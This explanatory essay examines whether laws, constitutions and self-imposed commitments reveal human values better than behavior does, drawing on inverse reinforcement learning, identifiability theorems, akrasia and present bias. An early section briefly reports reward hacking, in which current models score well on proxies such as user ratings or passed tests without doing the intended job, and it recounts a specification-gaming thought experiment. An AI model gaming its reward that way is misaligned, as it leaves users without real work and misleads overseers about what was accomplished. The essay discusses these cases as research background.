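# Laws, constitutions and voluntary commitments as evidence of human values in value learning

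## The question, and what counts as evidence of a value

Value learning is the attempt to build systems that infer people's values from evidence, rather than pursue a goal their designers fixed in advance. In most of this work, the evidence is behavior, and the system infers what people want from what they choose. But people also make rules to restrain themselves. They lock away their savings, ask casinos to turn them away, pass statutes and ratify constitutions, and then often do what they made the rules to prevent. When people's behavior conflicts with their rules, the system has to decide how much weight to give each.

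Someone who drinks wine every night has given a friend the key to their cellar and told the friend not to give it back. The friend keeps the key, and the person buys a bottle on the way home. A software assistant that orders the household's groceries has to decide whether to put wine on the list. The drinking suggests that it should, but giving away the key suggests that it shouldn't. The person did both freely, so checking the facts further won't settle the question. Which should the assistant rely on?

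### Why designers want systems to infer values

The problem would not arise if designers could write down the right goal, but Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that they can't do this for a very capable system. An instruction to cure cancer, for example, does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. An earlier proposal was to train a system to recognize happy faces and voices and then have it bring about as many as possible. Soares pointed out that the easiest way to do this is to manufacture huge numbers of small smiling puppets. Forbidding puppets doesn't help much, because the system will still maximize the same count by the easiest method that nobody has forbidden.

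Soares suggested an indirect alternative, in which engineers may be able to train a system on examples to recognize outcomes that people value. Nobody can write a formal definition of a cat that works on video either, but engineers can train a system to recognize cats this way.

In 2015 this was mostly an argument about hypothetical machines, but engineers now regularly complain about it in practice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how developers train current models on stand-ins for what they care about, such as user ratings in place of helpful conversation and passed tests in place of working code, and how the models find strategies that score well without doing the intended job.

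A program that learns from examples can learn the wrong thing. Soares retells an old parable about a program that learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well until someone tried it on new pictures. The tank photographs had all been taken on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to detect brightness. A value learner can make the same kind of mistake, and almost certainly will if it sees only what people do, because valuing something and failing to resist it look alike in such data. De Font-Reaulx (2025) also observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can show through their actions. A learner therefore has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample.

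*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides value learning into identifying which values bear on a decision, estimating how a given person ranks them, and aggregating different people's rankings. The drinker example is an estimation problem. Laws are a more unusual case because a legislature has already done some of the aggregation, through bargaining and voting, before a learner uses them as evidence.

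### Four things called "values"

Part of the trouble with the drinker is that "value" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those inferred from their choices), informed preferences, interests, and values in the moral sense. Four categories, drawn slightly differently from Gabriel's, are enough for comparing restraints with conduct.

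A momentary want is a desire a person feels now, such as the drinker's desire for wine at nine in the evening. A settled preference holds steady across occasions, and the person plans around it. The drinker might steadily prefer to have wine on Saturdays and none during the week. What a person endorses on reflection is what they would stand by after thinking it over, knowing the facts. This can differ from a settled preference, since people can hold a preference for decades without examining it. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, gives the case of people who have had so little that they have come to want little. Their preference may be stable, but they might still reject it if they saw how they came to have it.

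In the remaining sense, a value is a standard that members of a community hold one another to, and it need not match what any one member wants. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected more than 130,000 short examples of moral judgment from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. They threw out scenarios on which the people labeling them disagreed too much, so the remaining judgments are shared partly because of that filter. Such a data set might show that people think it wrong to drive drunk, but it would give little evidence about whether a particular drinker wants to give up wine.

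Developers already ask their systems to distinguish some of these senses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, separates a user's immediate desires from their final goals and their long-term wellbeing. It accepts only the reliance on Claude that a user "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may have no wish to learn to write it, and then Claude can simply supply it, but the case changes if they have said that they want to improve their own skills. An earlier remark about oneself can therefore override what the present request seems to show, which is a mild form of the drinker's problem.

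Most technical methods don't account for any of this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that the standard approaches, despite their differences, assume that a single objective with unchanging authority can represent a person's preferences. A learner that makes this assumption has to explain away either the drinking or the key.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that revealed preferences bundle together impulse, addiction, social pressure and real commitment. Someone who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must then decide which conditions distort, and that this can't be determined from the preferences themselves. *Beyond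 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the milder argument that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values but aren't the right target for alignment.

The reply about distorting conditions applies directly to the drinker. An engineer who calls the nightly bottle a lapse has put their own view of drinking into the system. Much of the cellar key's appeal is that it looks like the drinker's own judgment about which choices to discount.

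### Four kinds of evidence

People's everyday behavior is the evidence used in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's goals from its observed actions. Gabriel credits behavioral data with being readily available and allowing a system to respond in real time. One disadvantage is that the data don't cover situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, partly because a person may click on a link without benefiting from the content or caring about it.

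Statements are what people say they want, in surveys or conversation. They can cover situations that nobody has faced yet. They also require almost no effort or sacrifice to make, which is both convenient and a weakness.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compare behavior and statements as evidence of what people value. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each user these tweets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see more like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so judged by their behavior,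 they prefer it. Yet the users did not prefer the political tweets it picked, and its selection as a whole was angrier and more hostile to the other political side. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt the timelines from what users said they valued, the anger and hostility fell, but the new timelines may have favored tweets that users already agreed with.

A smaller study may help explain why stated and revealed preferences diverge. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. They screened out people without this gap, so the study can't show how common it is. Participants mostly blamed the ranking. When asked to put together a feed for an invented person, they built one of higher quality than a reference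 feed designed to maximize engagement. People seem to use different standards when they arrange the options somebody will later choose from than when they choose for themselves, and making rules is a way of arranging those options.

A voluntary commitment is a restriction or penalty that a person or body accepts for itself without being forced to. Like behavior, it is an act, often one that requires giving something up, and like a statement, it is about other acts. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) describes real counterparts to the invented drinker. In a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, all of them regular drinkers, some were offered a choice between a payment that depended on arriving sober at the study office and an unconditional payment. Over a third chose the sobriety payment even when the unconditional one was higher than the most they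 could earn by being sober. In effect, they gave up at least about a tenth of a day's income to make their own drinking expensive.

The payments raised the share of men who turned up sober by 13 percentage points, but total drinking hardly changed because the men shifted it to later in the day. An observer who measured only total drinking would have missed the change, and one who saw only the choice of payment might have concluded that the men wanted to give up alcohol. That conclusion goes too far, since they paid to be sober during the day. A commitment is evidence about the specific thing it restricts, and a learner should be cautious about inferring anything broader from it.

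Laws are rules that a body with authority adopts for a population. A constitution is a law that is usually harder to change. In the cellar key example, the person who makes the rule is also the person it restrains, but a law may restrain people other than those who make it. A teetotaler who votes for early closing hours, for example, gives up nothing. A rule is also distinct from the value behind it, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) puts rules, preferences and values in separate categories. The distinction matters here because the same closing hour could express concern for drinkers' health or for their neighbors' sleep.

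### Weighing one fact against another

The likelihood ratio gives a common scale for all four kinds. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a person holds some value, divided by its probability if they do not. A ratio above 1 counts in favor of the value, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. *Likelihood ratio*, from the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a murder in which Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs. White with probability 5%, so a knife wound favors Plum over Mrs. White as the killer by 5 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds.

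According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, so a rare event and a common one can be equally strong evidence.

Here is the drinker in these terms. The numbers are invented, and the value in question is a settled wish to stop drinking.

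| Evidence | Probability if the person wants to stop | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the key to a friend | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Drinks tonight | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2/3 |

Start at even odds, 1 to 1. Then

1 × 10 × 2/3 ≈ 6.7,

so the odds are about 6.7 to 1 that the person wants to stop, or a probability of roughly 87%. The assistant should probably leave the wine off the list, or at least ask.

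The drinking is such weak evidence because most people who want to stop will still drink on a given night, as will most people who are content. Giving away the key is unusual in both groups, but ten times rarer among people who are content. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, once we know whether the person wants to stop, their giving away the key doesn't change the probability that they drink tonight. That simplification is tolerable for one night, but whether it holds becomes a serious question over many nights.

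The answer depends on what "value" means in the hypothesis. If the question is whether the person wants a glass of wine right now, tonight's drinking is excellent evidence and the key is poor evidence. So the two facts don't strictly contradict each other. The assistant still has to decide which sense of "value" to use when writing the grocery list, and it can't settle that by calculating a likelihood ratio.

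The answer also depends on the numbers, especially the 0.02. If the drinker kept a spare key in a drawer, they would give up nothing by handing over the other one, and someone with no wish to stop might do it to end an argument. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.15, the key's ratio drops from 10 to 4/3. The combined odds become 8 to 9, slightly against a wish to stop, and the drinking is now stronger evidence than the key.

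### Two versions of the thesis

The thesis that self-imposed restraints reveal values better than everyday conduct does has two versions. The unconditional version holds that a voluntary commitment is always stronger evidence than the behavior it conflicts with, meaning that it always shifts the odds by a larger factor. The spare key example shows that this does not follow from probability theory alone. It could be true only if people so rarely made commitments that required little sacrifice or were just for show that a learner could ignore the possibility.

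Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, uses the motto "Do as we say, not as we do" to oppose proposals that AI systems learn values by observing human behavior. By "say", Johnston means "legislate" through an effective democratic process.

The conditional version holds that commitments are the stronger evidence under certain conditions and may be the weaker evidence otherwise. It is easier to defend, but it has no definite meaning until someone names the conditions. They must be conditions a learner can check beforehand, such as whether there was a spare key. Otherwise, anyone can defend the thesis against a counterexample by deciding afterwards that the commitment was never a real one.

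## What observed behavior can show: inverse reinforcement learning

The likelihood ratios in the drinker example came from invented probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to calculate such probabilities for behavior and use them to infer an agent's reward function, the rule that represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

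The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, but economists had been working on almost the same problem since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. Economists infer preferences mainly to predict how people would respond to a new policy, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark, while engineers want a reward function they can train a machine on. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Without asking travelers how they weigh things like traffic against scenery, researchers inferred their route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

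### From actions to a reward function

An IRL model starts with a set of states, which are the situations a person can be in, and the actions available in each. It also includes the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. For the drinker, one state might be "nine in the evening, wine in the house", and the actions might be opening the wine and making tea.

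The learner then tries a candidate reward function. Under that function, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards, so the value of opening the wine includes the effect of a headache the next day.

Next the learner needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that they always take the most valuable action, a single slip could rule out the right reward function. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start from the standard model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

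P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s under the candidate reward function, and the sum runs over every available action b. The rationality parameter α measures how reliably the person picks better options. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Economists call this the logit model, and machine learning researchers call it softmax or Boltzmann rationality.

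Suppose wine has a value of 1 and tea has a value of 0. With α = 2, the probability that the person opens the wine is e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. With α = 0.5 it is about 62%, and with α = 5 it is over 99%.

The last step is Bayes' rule, which turns these predictions around:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The learner multiplies the prior probability of a reward function R by the probability of the observed actions under R. Suppose there are only two candidates: wine is better than tea by 1, or tea is better than wine by 1. With α = 2, an evening of drinking wine has a probability of 88% under the first and 12% under the second. The likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4, in favor of a preference for wine. If the evenings are independent given the reward function, a second evening of wine raises the ratio to about 55, and a full week raises it to about 1.2 million.

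Giving away the cellar key had a ratio of 10 in the other direction, so on this model two evenings of drinking are enough to outweigh it. Drinking was much weaker evidence in the earlier table, because the table assumed that someone who wants to stop still drinks on 60% of nights. No α can produce that figure if wanting to stop means that tea has the higher value, because in the standard model people choosing between two options take the one they value more at least half the time. A lower α only means that it takes more evenings to reach the same conclusion. At α = 0.2 each evening has a ratio of about 1.2, but the combined ratio for a month is still about 400.

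Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day and regrets it. The standard model treats errors as random, so they should cancel out over time, but the smoker makes the same error every day. A learner with this model becomes more certain of the wrong answer as it collects data. Evans and colleagues therefore build specific biases, such as present bias, into the choice model.

Economists and engineers also interpret the formula differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume a person always makes the best choice, and that it looks random only because the observer can't see everything that affects it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same formula as a form of noisy optimality, meaning that people aim for the best option and sometimes miss. When our drinker makes tea one evening,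 it may be a good decision for unseen reasons or a slip, and the formula gives it the same probability in both cases.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cooperative version of IRL, in which a person and a machine both work toward the person's reward but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to act in ways that help the machine learn the reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues describe this line of work as learning from demonstrations that people choose for the information they convey rather than the reward they bring. A drinker who knows that the grocery assistant is watching might hand over the key partly to show it what they want.

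### Many reward functions, one pattern of behavior

Even if the choice model is exactly right, behavior doesn't determine the reward function. Ng and Russell recognized this in 2000. For example, if every action earned a reward of zero, any behavior would be optimal. Their method chose the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable way to break the tie, but the data don't rule out the other reward functions.

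Behavior alone doesn't show how strong a preference is unless the learner knows how rational the person is. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a demonstrator whose rationality parameter α differs from the one the learner assumes behaves exactly like a demonstrator with a rescaled reward. If we double every reward and halve α, every choice probability stays the same. A strong wish with poor follow-through therefore looks just like a mild wish with good follow-through. This is a problem for a learner that has to decide how much a person's sobriety matters to them. People who are still finding out what they like reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all we know about such people is that their choices become nearly optimal on average, we can generally recover only their preferred action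 in each situation.

Observed behavior also doesn't show where in a sequence of events the reward comes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof that behavior determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state that the person in effect gains on entering and loses on leaving, adjusted for discounting. These gains and losses cancel, so they don't affect what anyone does.

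A related problem arises with a gambling machine that pays out once in every hundred plays. Someone who plays it every day might get a reward of 1 from each play, or a reward of 100 from each win and nothing from playing itself. The expected reward per play is 1 in both cases, so the behavior is identical. But if the machine stops paying out, they should keep playing under the first reward function and leave under the second.

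Skalse and Abate prove that such ambiguity does no harm under the standard choice models as long as the learner uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it learned it. This guarantee does not extend to new environments. That is a serious limitation for value learning, since designers want an inferred reward function so that a system can act well in situations its data don't cover.

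Missing data make values even harder to infer from behavior. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that records of behavior may omit things the decision-maker saw. A doctor might withhold a drug because of something seen at the bedside but not recorded, and a learner working from the chart could conclude that the doctor cares little about treating the disease.

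More observation can help with some of these problems. Watching the gambler at machines with different odds would soon show whether they play for the game or the money. But a deeper ambiguity remains however much the learner sees.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behavior, so it includes all of the person's biases, forgetfulness and lapses of will. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, meaning everything the person would do in every state, then

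p(R) = π.

The learner must infer the person's reward function, R, but can observe only their policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the learner already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The learner can then predict the person's behavior perfectly and would learn nothing new from further observation.

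It still can't recover the reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce the same policy. The following three pairs of planner and reward function all fit a drinker who gives away the key and then buys a bottle.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the drinker |
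|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wanted to give away the key and wanted to buy the bottle |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wanted to do neither, and always acts against their own wishes |
| Indifferent: does the same things under every reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |

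The pairs make identical predictions in every situation, so no experiment on the drinker's behavior could distinguish them, but they imply completely different things about what would be good for the drinker. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the drinker's behavior.

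The same point affects the likelihood ratios. To find the probability of a policy given a reward function, the learner has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The left-hand side can't be calculated without P(p), a prior probability for each planner. The 60% in the drinker's table, for instance, was a guess about how often people who want to stop fail to do so, and therefore about their planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

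### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The obvious reply is that the three pairs are absurd. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Perhaps a learner could do the same and arrive at a sensible account of the drinker.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. Applying a planner to a reward function yields a policy, so any pair that fits the drinker must contain enough information to reproduce the drinker's policy, and can't be much simpler than that policy. But once we have the policy, each absurd pair takes only a few extra lines of code. The indifferent planner, for example, is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

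A sensible account needs more information. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and opinions on this vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this qualitative part of the argument as a conjecture.

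They have a firmer argument, which starts by reversing the signs of both the correct planner and the correct reward function, whatever those are. The new pair produces exactly the same behavior and takes hardly any more code to describe, so a preference for simplicity can't even distinguish what the drinker wants from its opposite.

The possible ways around this problem don't help much. Complexity depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description, but they would have to know the correct pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the absurd pairs, at least if planners can read the code of reward functions. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't exclude them either, since a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible. If we required the planner and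 the reward function to be about equally complex, we could still divide the situations into two groups and use a different absurd pair in each.

People still infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. Their paper calls them normative assumptions. An engineer who uses the softmax formula with a positive α has made one, which rules out the anti-rational drinker.

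### How much an error in the choice model matters

A learner has to assume some choice model, and no simple model of people is exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Mistakes about α seem fairly manageable. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on simulated agents in grid worlds, using four levels of rationality from random to optimal and pairing every true level with every assumed level. It appeared better to underestimate rationality slightly than to overestimate it, which in our example would mean treating every slip as something the person wanted.

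Other errors are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor (how heavily a person weighs later rewards against sooner ones) or about what actions lead to, the standard choice models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. These are worst-case results, so a typical error may be much smaller. Still, when someone makes a plan and then abandons it, the discount factor is exactly what is in doubt, and that person may not have a single one.

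Schwarzer and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate that applies more directly to the drinker. A learner that assumes the softmax model is guaranteed to find the right course of action in the long run only if people take their best action more often than any other. Someone who wants to stop drinking but drinks most nights fails this condition. The failure would produce no warning. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the learner would still arrive at a well-defined reward function, but it might not be the person's own.

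People can also misperceive the results of their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and sometimes mistakes a failure for a success. If a machine pays out 30% of the time and a gambler remembers half of the losses as wins, the gambler experiences a success rate of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%. This gambler behaves exactly like one who remembers correctly and plays a machine that pays out 65% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two apart. In their simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than chance, with 50% accuracy.

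Intervening can help if the bias grows stronger as the person becomes more confident. An observer can then force a run of failures and see who gives up on the option. This took 16 to 27 rounds in the simulations. Biechy and colleagues consider even that too disruptive for real people, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice. The test also works only if the person has one of the kinds of bias in the model, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies.

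Schwarzer and colleagues avoid specifying a choice model. They train a system to infer reward functions directly from behavior, using many examples of behavior paired with the reward function behind each. The method worked in simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were very poor. But someone has to supply the correct reward functions for training. That is easy when an experimenter has told people which object to pick up. For the drinker, whoever supplies the reward function must first decide whether the key or the bottle shows what the person wants.

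### Commitments are behavior too

Nightly drinking remains ambiguous even if the learner also looks at commitments. Giving away the key, signing a contract, voting for a law and saying "I want to stop" are all actions, so they are already part of the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A learner that knew every promise the drinker had ever made, and every law the drinker had ever supported, would still face the same three absurd pairs.

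More believable pairs also fit. In one, the drinker wants to be sober, and the planner works well in the afternoon but badly at nine in the evening. In another, the drinker wants to drink, and the planner works well in the evening but gives in to social pressure when a worried friend visits. Both explain why the key changed hands and why the drinker bought a bottle on the way home. Most people who hear the story will favor the first explanation, I suspect because they have been in similar situations.

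 The drinker's actions don't favor either one.

Ranking commitments above daily acts is therefore a normative assumption. The assumption is that people's planners are more reliable when people make rules than when they live under them, and a designer could build it in by giving rule-making a higher α. Observation alone can't establish it. A survey might find that most people who locked away their savings were glad of it a year later, but that would support the ranking only if we also assumed that what people are glad of later is a good guide to what they value.

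The alternatives are no more neutral. Trusting the nightly drinking over the key means assuming that planners are more reliable in the evening, and giving every act the same α means assuming that they are equally reliable all day. Given the theorem, both the thesis that restraints are better evidence and its opposite need a defense of their assumptions about planners, so the theorem doesn't count against the thesis. The conditional version has an advantage here because it can distinguish cases where rule-making is reliable from cases where it isn't, such as the spare key.

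### Signs of lying about values

A learner might get further by looking at how people arrive at their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check in her code whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. That works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

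Armstrong has also suggested a more accessible source of evidence. People who claim values they don't hold often grimace or hesitate, which suggests that they are lying badly. But it is puzzling how they could lie about their values if nobody could ever establish what those values are. Armstrong proposes that people carry a model of their own values, and that evolution reuses this model for interpreting others. In his account, values therefore feel like facts, and lying about them triggers the same reactions as lying about facts.

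Developers could therefore train a system to detect lies about factual matters, where they can check the truth, and then apply it to what people say about their values. This relies on the normative assumption that lies about values resemble lies about facts. That assumes much less than a complete theory of human irrationality, and it leaves open whether a drinker's values are shown by handing over the key or by drinking. The system might catch a drinker who hands over one key while thinking of the spare, or a legislator who praises a bill without believing in it. It could not be applied to the text of a statute, because there is no face or voice to examine.

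The main weakness is that people can be sincere and wrong. Someone may honestly believe that they love animals and never notice how often they act otherwise. A drinker can sincerely give up the only key to their liquor cabinet, then buy a bottle on the way home. Sincere statements may also reveal little about priorities. "I value animals" is compatible with almost any behavior, whereas "I value animals more than economic growth" rules some behavior out.

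## Acting against one's own judgment, and how a learner can model it

A drinker may sincerely give up the key and then buy a bottle, knowing exactly what they are doing. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, which means freely acting against one's own judgment of what is best. The softmax model allows for occasional slips but not for habitual akrasia, so a learner that uses it mistakes nightly drinking for a preference. To avoid this, the learner needs some account of how people can regularly do what they think is worse.

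### Akrasia and what resembles it

The word *akrasia* combines a Greek prefix of negation with *kratos*, meaning strength or power. According to the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will*, this means power over oneself in the face of temptation, and Aristotle described self-controlled people as mastering even temptations that defeat most others. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that akrasia exists, since nobody who believes that a better course is open to them would continue with a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes a 1970 paper by Donald Davidson as the great influence on the modern debate. On Davidson's definition, people act akratically if they intentionally do one thing while believing that they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. Davidson was certain that this happens, but had to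 reconcile it with two plausible principles, that people want most what they judge to be best and that when they are free they do what they want most. His answer was that akratic people see that their reasons as a whole favor one option, but never conclude that it is better. A detective can likewise see that all the evidence points to one suspect without yet concluding that the suspect is guilty.

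Critics think this leaves out ordinary cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have already concluded that abstaining is best.

R. M. Hare, by contrast, sided with Socrates. He held that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something will do it if they can, so the surest way to discover their moral principles is to study what they do. A learner that treats every choice as a sign of what the person values makes much the same assumption. Hare explained apparent counterexamples by saying that the person either couldn't help it or didn't really hold the judgment. Both happen, but J. L. Austin pointed out that someone can take a second helping of ice cream at a formal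 dinner, against their principles, calmly and without losing control.

Still, several other things can produce the same record of a person who says they won't drink and then drinks. One is compulsion, since someone in severe withdrawal may be unable to stop themselves from drinking. Another is ignorance, as when a guest accepts a glass of punch without knowing it contains rum. People also change their minds. Someone who gave up wine in January might decide in March, after thinking it over, that a glass on Saturdays does no harm. Others are hypocrites, like a man who tells a disapproving aunt that everyone ought to drink less but doesn't believe it. Those who think akrasia is only an excuse suspect that most cases are like this.

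A learner should draw a different conclusion in each case. The hypocrite's drinking is better evidence than his words, and after a real change of mind, recent behavior is better evidence than an old promise. The glass of punch is no evidence of whether the guest wants alcohol. In akrasia, a person freely and knowingly acts against a judgment they hold at that moment, which gives the learner a reason not to infer the person's values from the act alone. The judgment can still be bad, though. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and akratically fails to do it.

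People can also go against their preferences by keeping a commitment. In *Decisions Against Preferences*, Messerli and Reuter asked participants to imagine that they had agreed to help someone move furniture, and that friends then invited them to spend the day at a lake. Of those who said they would help with the move, about 31% had just rated the day at the lake as more valuable. In a second study, participants were first told that a rating should take in everything good and bad about an option, and the figures were 37% for helping an acquaintance and 26% for helping a colleague. The choices were hypothetical, and some participants may not have counted the promise when they rated the options. Even so, the results are a reason for caution when learning values from commitments, because keeping a promise may show that a person values keeping promises but very little about whether they like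 what they promised to do.

### Breaking a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that most of this literature has misidentified weakness of will. He argues that ordinary people use the term to mean abandoning a resolution, which is an intention formed in advance to hold out against inclinations one expects to feel. On his definition, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, weak-willed people unreasonably revise a resolution because of the very inclinations it should have defeated. Someone who resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday is weak-willed if they stay home because they feel lazy, but not if they stay home because they have broken a leg.

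A drinker who has never resolved to stop, but drinks every night while thinking that tea would be better, is akratic and has broken no resolution. Another drinker resolves in the afternoon not to drink, but by nine has decided that a bottle would be best after all, and drinks it. They have broken a resolution but aren't akratic, because they now think they are doing the right thing. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments on how people use the term "weakness of will". They tentatively concluded that it covers a cluster of features that neither acting against one's judgment nor breaking a resolution quite captures.

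The difference affects when a learner should ask people what they want. Holton argues that temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their behavior. If so, when an assistant asks the drinker at nine in the evening, the drinker may sincerely say they want wine, and the assistant will detect no conflict unless it also has evidence of what they wanted that afternoon.

It is less clear that resolutions work. In Holton's account, a resolution is an intention plus a second intention about the first, which together prevent the change of judgment. Liberman (2016) objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation can wear down the second intention as easily as the first. Giving the key to a friend is less vulnerable to this, because the friend still has it at nine, whatever the drinker thinks by then.

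### Present bias

Economists have a simple formula for plans that people make and then abandon. It describes present bias, the extra weight that people give to the immediate moment. Laibson (2018) writes the value of a course of action, as the person sees it at time t, as

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is how good or bad things are for the person at time t, and δ is the ordinary discount factor. The present-bias parameter β reduces the weight of everything after the present by the same proportion. If β is 1, the formula becomes standard exponential discounting, which IRL normally assumes.

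Take β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so that there is no other discounting. Exercise costs 6 on the day and yields 8 the day after. Judged the day before, it is worth

0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1,

but on the day it is worth

−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2.

The person therefore plans to exercise and then doesn't, and the same thing will happen tomorrow. They change course because the effort, which counted for half while it was in the future, now counts in full, not because they have learned anything new about exercise.

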